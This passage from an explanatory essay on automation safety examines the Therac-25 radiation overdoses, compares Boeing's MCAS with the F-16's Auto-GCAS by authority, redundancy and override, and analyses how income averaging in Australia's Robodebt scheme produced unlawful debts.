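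| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer and tissue death; the patient survived with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; the patient died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain injury; the patient died three weeks later |
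| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | The patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April |

The operators had little chance of noticing an overdose. In the first Tyler accident, the console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a dose of 6 units when the operator had requested 202. The true dose was so large that it overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation, and they gave a low reading. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did, and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door.

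### An edit within eight seconds

The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the second accident there. They found that the overdose depended on how fast she corrected a typing mistake. Most treatments used X-rays, so she had typed "x" for the mode out of habit and then had to go back and change it to "e".

The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated by writing to and reading from the same places in memory. Leveson and Turner give the sequence as follows, with a warning that AECL's own account leaves some questions open:

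1. The operator types "x" and moves the cursor down to the command line. One task stores a code for X-ray mode and records that she has finished entering data.
2. A second task reads part of the code and loads the beam settings for X-rays. It then begins to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds she moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The stored code changes to electron mode.
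4. The second task should notice the edit and start again. But it looks for edits only while a certain marker is set, and it clears the marker after the first short delay instead of after the last magnet. It misses the change.
5. A third task reads the other part of the code, which is now correct, and turns the turntable to the electron position.
6. The second task finishes. The record still shows that data entry is complete, so the program moves on with X-ray settings for the beam and electron equipment in its path.

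The screen showed electron mode and "beam ready", but no part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable's position. This kind of fault is called a race condition because the result depends on the order in which concurrent events happen. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

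As a first, physical remedy, AECL told clinics by letter to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and hold the switch contacts open with insulating tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the danger, and made the inconvenience of disabling the key seem more important than the need to do so.

### A counter that returned to zero

A different fault caused the second Yakima overdose. The operator had put the turntable in its mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

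During setup, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable unless Class3 was zero.

Class3 occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command during one of those passes. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path, and neither the target nor the scanning magnets were in use.

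The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran each time, the check was missing for about a tenth of a second in every 26 seconds. Ordinary testing could easily miss this gap, even though it recurred at regular intervals. AECL corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on every pass instead of adding to it.

Leveson and Turner could not establish which faults caused the first three overdoses. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident was probably an earlier case of the Yakima fault.

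### The safety analysis of 1983

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that errors in running the program come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

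The tree did contain boxes for computer failure. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, but justified neither number in its report. Under AECL's assumptions, the boxes apparently covered only errors caused by hardware faults or interference. At Tyler, the computer was working but running a faulty program.

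Engineers can give a meaningful failure rate for a part that wears out. They run a thousand switches until some fail, and other switches made the same way and used under the same conditions will fail at about the same rate. A software design error, however, is in every copy from the first day, and it causes harm whenever certain inputs arrive at a certain moment. How often that happens depends on the people and equipment around the program.

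Suppose an operator changes "x" to "e" five times a month and takes 20 seconds each time. The Tyler fault never appears. With practice she gets faster, until one correction in ten falls within the dangerous interval. The machine now overdoses a patient every two months on average, although the program has not changed. No one could have predicted these overdoses from the machine's record during the period when she was slower.

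Fault trees also multiply probabilities. If two switches each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion uses. Two copies of a program with the same mistake don't offer this protection, because the same inputs make both fail. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed one of the turntable's switches, though it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed that this improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson suspects that this figure came from multiplying a switch's failure rate by those of other interlocks. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that the claim had been a reason for not believing that the machine had overdosed the first patient there.

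A record of trouble-free operation is better evidence than an invented probability, but the Therac-25's record was too short. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) puts it at about 50,000 flawless hours, but even the lowest safety level in the relevant standard would require 300,000. A longer record would count only if the conditions of use stayed the same. In her appendix, Leveson notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

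Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, argues that engineers can make decisions about risk without probabilities, although engineers often say they cannot. Her example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and therefore excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none in the programme since. This record shows that an organisation can manage a serious hazard without such numbers, but it does not prove that excluding them prevented losses, because that rule was only one part of the programme. Leveson also argues that anyone who knew enough about a software fault to calculate its probability would know enough to fix it.

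### The same fault behind an interlock

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wanted to know whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. Students trained on this machine, and whenever a new class began, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. Borger found that new students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses.

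The Therac-20 had the same software error. AECL had reused its routines in the newer machine, although AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of this. In the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error blew some fuses at the centre but harmed nobody.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compares simplified mathematical models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 by calculating which departures from the normal sequence of keystrokes each tolerates. The Therac-20 model is strictly more robust because its interlock blocks the command to fire until the flattener is in place. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) finds that the Therac-25 model tolerates repeated presses of the Enter key but not a change of mode. The 2023 paper also removes the race condition by changing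 only the terminal software, which avoids the expense of extra hardware. This repair would have helped at Tyler but would not have changed the counter at Yakima.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same purpose and left people much the same work. With both, a doctor prescribed the treatment, an operator entered it and started the beam, and nobody had to block a mismatched beam by hand. Both contained the same type of computer, and neither chose its own course of action. They differed in how they kept a high-current beam from reaching a patient. The Therac-20 used circuits and mechanical parts that worked without calculation, much as Watt's governor holds an engine's speed, while the Therac-25 relied on computation by software.

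An analyst can find this difference by asking what has to go wrong before the beam can injure someone. In the Therac-20, the program and a separate protective device both had to fail, whereas in the Therac-25 a mistake in the program was enough. An analyst who asked only how automated each machine was, or whether it contained a computer, would have missed this.

The older interlocks had an advantage both because they were hardware and because they worked independently of the software. Hardware also fails, but usually in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to guard against. Leveson and Turner accept that programmers can build protection into software. But a software check that shares a processor and memory with the program it checks can fail along with it, and at Yakima the fault was in the check itself.

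### Was management the main cause?

Management and incident reporting could also explain the accidents. In June 1985 the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the engineers told him it could not. The injured patient sued that autumn, but AECL did not investigate. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused the first patient's burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The Tyler physicist said AECL gave him much the same answer in March. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and the clinics learned about one another's accidents mostly by word of mouth.

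In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to install the device and to stop operators from resuming treatment with one key after a dose-rate fault. AECL did not install the device, and it still allowed one-key retries but reduced the limit from five to three.

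It is uncertain how many accidents these changes would have prevented. The device would probably have stopped the 1987 overdose at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position. At Tyler, the turntable was in the electron-mode position the operator had requested, but the beam was wrong, so a device that checked only the position might have let it through. The restriction on restarting also would not have prevented the first exposure, which lasted less than a second.

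Leveson's retrospective describes accidents as the product of technical, human, organisational and regulatory factors acting together, and does not treat management as the main cause. The first of its nine headings is overconfidence in software, under which she criticises engineers for removing hardware protection. Poor investigation of incidents is another. Her account also counts against *Software is infrastructure* (2025), which calls a race condition in the code "the root cause". The fast-editing fault explains the two Tyler overdoses, but the counter fault at Yakima needed a separate repair.

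The Therac-20 is the best evidence against treating management as the main cause. The Chicago centre's machine had been blowing fuses since the centre acquired it, and nobody traced the cause until after the Tyler deaths. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) claims that no one reported the Therac-20's shutdowns to the designers of the Therac-25. Reporting was therefore poor for both machines, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the independent interlocks, injured people. The machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that bad management better explains why the overdoses continued than why the first one was possible. However, the company also decided to leave out the interlocks, so "management" can cover both explanations without identifying which part of the machine an analyst should examine.

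After the second Yakima accident, in 1987, the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure the machine's safety, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan also included a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the program did. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software fault, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima accident, even though its cause was a different fault from the one at Tyler. AECL had not yet installed those changes nine months after the Tyler accidents.

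## Two aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

Unlike the Therac-25, which fired only when an operator told it to, some machines can take control from the person operating them. Two such systems, both on aircraft, have very different safety records. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, it repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots. Both systems are software that follows rules engineers wrote beforehand, and neither chooses its own goal or learns in flight.

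### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea machines, ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the wording that later researchers mostly use, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
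| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

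In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. One system can automate each function to a different degree, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust. The smoke alarm, for example, automates only the first two.

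### What MCAS was for

Two official inquiries examined how Boeing designed MCAS and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation.

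Boeing gave the MAX larger, more efficient engines than earlier 737s had. The new engines did not fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the nose was already high, engine thrust could pitch it up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling on the control column felt its resistance weaken, but the rules require a smooth response.

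Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which proved unsatisfactory, and then added MCAS. When the angle of attack was high and the wing flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

### One sensor and repeated activation

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used one sensor per flight, alternating between them, so it never compared their readings. If the sensor in use read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight.

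Such sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House Committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases of sensor damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

Pilots could turn the stabiliser back with electric trim switches, which interrupted MCAS. But MCAS then reset and started again if the sensor still gave a high angle. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and these repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

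Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given a falsely high angle of attack, which made MCAS activate more than 20 times. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. That flight also had a falsely high angle-of-attack reading.

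The sensors had received little scrutiny because their design was old. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the regulator examines the changes and the areas they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensing system as the previous 737, and that MCAS did not affect it. But the sensing system did affect MCAS, so the review recommended that regulators also examine areas "affecting a change".

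### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only at high speed and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could not have triggered it in ordinary flight.

In March 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when approaching a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit. An aircraft nearing a stall at low speed does not experience a high g-force, so the new version no longer required one to activate. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

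The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation but not to the total. Suppose a pilot turns the stabiliser back by 2 degrees after every activation, before MCAS starts again. Each round leaves the stabiliser half a degree further towards nose-down, so after eight rounds it is 4 degrees out of position. Pulling on the control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser, but a stabiliser far enough out of position can overpower the elevator.

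Boeing's engineers discussed almost exactly this sequence. In June 2016, after MCAS had counteracted a test pilot's trim, one engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", though he did not consider it a safety issue. Another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which would have been a sound design, but Boeing did not build it that way. Those at a meeting a week later concluded that other systems would react to such a fault and that MCAS needed no redesign.

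### How a reaction time determined the number of sensors

Aviation regulators grade failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The next grade down is called "hazardous". FAA guidance quoted by the House Committee does not permit a single failed part to cause a catastrophic failure.

MCAS's grade depended on how fast pilots would react. In November 2012 a Boeing engineer described simulator tests in which the stabiliser kept moving without a command. One pilot, working with a colleague, recognised the problem and responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch, which disconnects the stabiliser's electric motor, and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the grade, because some pilots might not recognise the failure quickly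 enough.

Boeing kept the grade at hazardous because it assumed that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway and would work as a team. Its internal documents called four seconds a typical reaction time, but six versions from between 2015 and 2018 also recorded the catastrophic result of a slower reaction. Boeing could find no record that it had sent any of the six to the FAA. The grade, which depended on the assumption that pilots would react quickly, was not severe enough to require a second sensor, so MCAS used only one.

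Applying the inequality that Rødseth and colleagues propose for ships would have exposed the error, because it uses the *longest* time an operator may need. Boeing had evidence that a professional test pilot could need more than ten seconds, which was long enough to lose the aircraft.

The real emergencies were harder to recognise than the simulated one. On Lion Air flight 610, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced false airspeed and altitude readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not evaluated the combined effect of these alarms on pilots. According to the House Committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

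The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS either. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it.

Boeing argued that crews could manage repeated MCAS activation with "well-understood piloting techniques". One crew managed it on the flight before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft, and landed safely. But the safety board compared this flight with the two that crashed and found that the pilots responded differently on each, and on none of them as Boeing had assumed. The pilots' response prevented a crash on only one of the three flights, so it was not a strong enough defence to justify omitting the second sensor.

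### An accurate description that concealed a difference

Boeing's choice of words also affected how closely the FAA examined MCAS. In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

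Boeing told the House Committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly identified it to the FAA by name and as new. The committee accepted that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Both functions were automation and both moved the stabiliser, but MCAS moved it faster and was meant to change how the control column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a separate document on this new use of the stabiliser. That document would probably have identified the danger of the stabiliser overpowering the elevator.

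### How Auto-GCAS recovers an aircraft

Auto-GCAS protects against *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped develop the system. Its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such accidents and estimates that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98 percent of them.

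The system repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the surrounding land from a stored digital map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares this path with the terrain, allowing a safety margin.
4. If the path clears the terrain, it does nothing. If any further delay would leave too little room, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

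When the aircraft reaches a safe altitude, the system returns control to the pilot, as Asia Times explains.

Suppose a jet is diving towards flat ground and losing 500 feet of altitude a second, a recovery would take 2,000 feet, and the margin is 500 feet. Auto-GCAS then takes control at 2,500 feet. At 3,500 feet the jet is seven seconds from the ground, but the system does not act yet because the pilot has two more seconds in which to pull up unaided.

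The developers chose this delay deliberately. They ranked their requirements, putting "do no harm" first, not impeding the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would constantly interrupt them. A sudden climb could also take a jet into the path of another in its formation. The developers therefore accepted that the system would miss some crashes in order to reduce unnecessary interventions.

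Auto-GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. Fighter Sweep describes a jet that fell from about 17,000 feet before the system began a recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. A jet diving straight down at that speed would cover the remaining height in about eight seconds. The whole episode lasted just under 30 seconds, and a pilot who blacks out from high g-forces can be incapacitated for longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that on 5 May 2016 Auto-GCAS recovered an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness during training.

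According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, flight tests of the system on the aircraft began in 2009, after nearly three decades of research. Air Combat Command, which operates the Air Force's fighters, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Even if the recoveries were independent trials under the same conditions, this result would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. That rate also excludes errors in which the system acts when it should not.

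The Air Force had installed Auto-GCAS on more than 600 F-16s by 2016 and introduced it on the F-35 in 2019. A photograph in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing Auto-GCAS components on 31 March 2026. According to the undated AFRL page, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

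### Almost the same place on the scale

Both systems perform all four functions without the pilot. MCAS acquired the angle of attack from a sensor, compared it with a threshold, and moved the stabiliser. Auto-GCAS acquires a position, predicts a path, compares it with the terrain, and flies the recovery. Neither requires approval or allows time for a veto, so both are at level 7 or higher for deciding and acting.

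Auto-GCAS and MCAS differ a little in how much information they give the pilot. A conscious pilot can hardly miss an Auto-GCAS recovery, which suggests level 7. MCAS fits level 8 or 9 better, because crews who had never heard of it could mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim. Boeing had considered a warning light, but the light would have indicated only that MCAS had failed to activate.

Above level 6, the scale ranks machines mainly by how much they tell the person. It has no level for a machine that acts first but that the person can still interrupt, and pilots could interrupt both MCAS and Auto-GCAS. It also does not distinguish good analysis from bad. MCAS only compared a single unchecked number with a threshold, but that analysis was as fully automated as Auto-GCAS's prediction of a flight path.

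The systems' labels are even less helpful for judging risk. The House Committee describes MCAS as an automated system, while Defence Blog quotes a description of Auto-GCAS as "the leading edge of autonomy" for aircraft with pilots. An analyst who assumed that autonomous systems were riskier than automated ones would have wrongly judged Auto-GCAS the more dangerous of the two. Neither system is very autonomous on the selection account, since MCAS had one response and Auto-GCAS flies one kind of recovery.

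### Authority, redundancy and override

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft based on the 767 airliner. Including that version in the comparison helps separate the design from the task.

| | MCAS on the 737 MAX before the crashes | MCAS on the KC-46 | Auto-GCAS on the F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | One angle-of-attack sensor at a time | At least two angle-of-attack sensors | GPS position and terrain map |
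| Limit on its action | 2.5 degrees per activation, with repeats | One limited movement per activation | One recovery, then control returns to the pilot |
| How the pilot stops it | Trim switches interrupt it; cutout switches stop it | Pulling back on the stick | Pilot override |

Authority, meaning what a machine may do without a person's consent, has several dimensions. Auto-GCAS has more authority than MCAS in one respect, because it controls the aircraft's whole path, while MCAS moved a single surface. But Auto-GCAS can do so only when a crash is imminent, and only until the aircraft is safe. MCAS could act on an aircraft that was in no danger and keep acting for as long as the false reading lasted.

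An unnecessary Auto-GCAS recovery usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas unnecessary MCAS activations shortly after take-off pushed aircraft towards the ground.

The evidence on redundancy comes mainly from the two versions of MCAS, because public accounts of Auto-GCAS give few details of its backups. Its GPS and terrain map are not backups for each other, since an error in either could cause the system to make a mistake. Comparing two angle-of-attack sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. This would have been enough for MCAS, which could have switched itself off when the two disagreed. Pilots would then have felt the control column slacken in a few rare manoeuvres. A function that an aircraft could not safely lose would need a third sensor to identify the faulty one. After the crashes, Boeing began changing MCAS on the MAX to use both sensors.

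Every version had an override, but the overrides required different things of the pilot. On the KC-46, the pilot could override the system by pulling back on the controls, which a pilot would do anyway when the nose drops. On the MAX, the pilots had to realise that the stabiliser was the problem, despite several alarms that indicated other problems, and then carry out a procedure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that designers remove or reduce hazards through design and depend as little as possible on pilots' actions.

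These three properties explain the difference between the two systems' records better than either label, but the records are not directly comparable. Auto-GCAS intervenes when the pilot is about to die, so almost any competent action helps. MCAS adjusted the handling of airliners that were usually flying normally, so any lives saved by its correct activations cannot be counted. One failure on an airliner can also kill far more people than one on a fighter. Counting a pilot as saved requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and most of the evidence for Auto-GCAS comes from the Air Force and the manufacturer.

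Disclosure might also explain part of the difference. F-16 pilots knew that Auto-GCAS existed, but the MAX manual left out MCAS. Boeing first sent airlines a message describing it on 10 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months after that message, so telling airlines about MCAS was not enough to prevent it. The KC-46 is a closer match for the MAX, but military crews fly it, and its record is informative only if its sensors have failed in the same way as the MAX's.

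The sequence of events in the crashes is better evidence than the totals. Comparing the angle with the second sensor's reading would have revealed that it was false before MCAS moved anything. If MCAS had been limited to one activation, the crews would have had one displacement to correct instead of a series. If pulling back had switched MCAS off, as it did on the KC-46, the pilots could have stopped it without knowing it was there.

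## Robodebt: arithmetic that made official decisions

Like MCAS, the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt acted on a single figure, a person's income as recorded by the tax office, without checking it against another source. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared these records with the earnings that benefit recipients had reported, and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have earned more than they declared. The central calculation was little more than division and subtraction. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and its results often wrong.

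### How averaging created debts

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who suddenly has no work gets help at once. But employers gave the tax office a total for the year or for some other period. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the program spread an annual total evenly over 26 fortnights, subtracted what the person had reported for each one, and treated any excess as undeclared earnings.

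Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, spends the other 13 out of work and on benefit, and reports all of this correctly.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefit | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| Error | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 | A$0 |

The total and the division are correct, but averaging adds A$1,000 of income that the person did not earn to each fortnight on benefit. Understating income in the working fortnights does not offset this, because the person claimed no benefit then.

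In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of earnings leaves it unchanged, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the payment by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the program calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing. DHS could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435.

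Better programming could not have solved this. Someone else might earn A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and hide it from DHS while claiming benefit, and their employer would report the same A$26,000. No calculation based only on the annual total can distinguish the two people.

In practice the program often averaged income over the period of employment that the employer had stated. If the employer in the example had stated the 13 fortnights worked, there would have been no false debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and even an accurate period can include weeks in which a casual worker had no shifts. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, says he warned about averaging in 2017, when his reaction was "they can't possibly have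 done that".

### The checks that DHS removed

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to be a reason to open a file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply more specific payment information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the averaged figure matched their real income.

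Robodebt treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. Recipients got a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, or their explanation was not accepted, the program averaged the tax figure and raised a debt. By late 2016, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files officers had once reviewed in a year.

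Recipients now had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although DHS had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told officers to direct people to the website. Some recipients had moved and never received a letter. Others logged in and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the program would then average it.

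DHS had evidence from its 2015 pilots that this would happen. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact, so DHS could expect to raise averaged debts against most of the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019) notes a more general risk that an algorithm's result can look objective and leave the person affected to argue against it.

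In safety analysis terms, the hazard was demanding money from someone who did not owe it, and the enquiry to the employer was a safety function. The enquiry worked because it gave DHS evidence that the tax total did not contain. Once DHS dropped it, DHS used the same figure both to suspect a debt and to confirm it. The recipient was then the only check, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise a fault quickly.

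The false assumption about income predated automation. DHS ran a manual version in 2015, in which officers handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. Moving the process online removed people who might have noticed the mistake and made it cheap to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

### Cost, findings and reforms

Sources differ on how many people were affected. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The government had expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023)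 puts the scheme's eventual cost at A$565 million.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials briefed ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. By March, the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed so fundamentally in a few weeks.

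DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, then resumed it when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found it consistent with the legislation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government cancelled the averaged debts, apologised and settled a class action in 2020. That settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

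The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

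The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations directly about automation. It said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules that outside experts can examine, and should also consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that agencies have carried out those on budget submissions and on dealings with the Ombudsman. But an opinion piece in The New Daily complained in April 2026 that nothing had changed on the automation framework or the audit body. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the welfare-law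 scholar Terry Carney says he thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes.

### Who decided?

AIhub quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts. For most recipients, then, no official had considered their case and concluded that they owed money.

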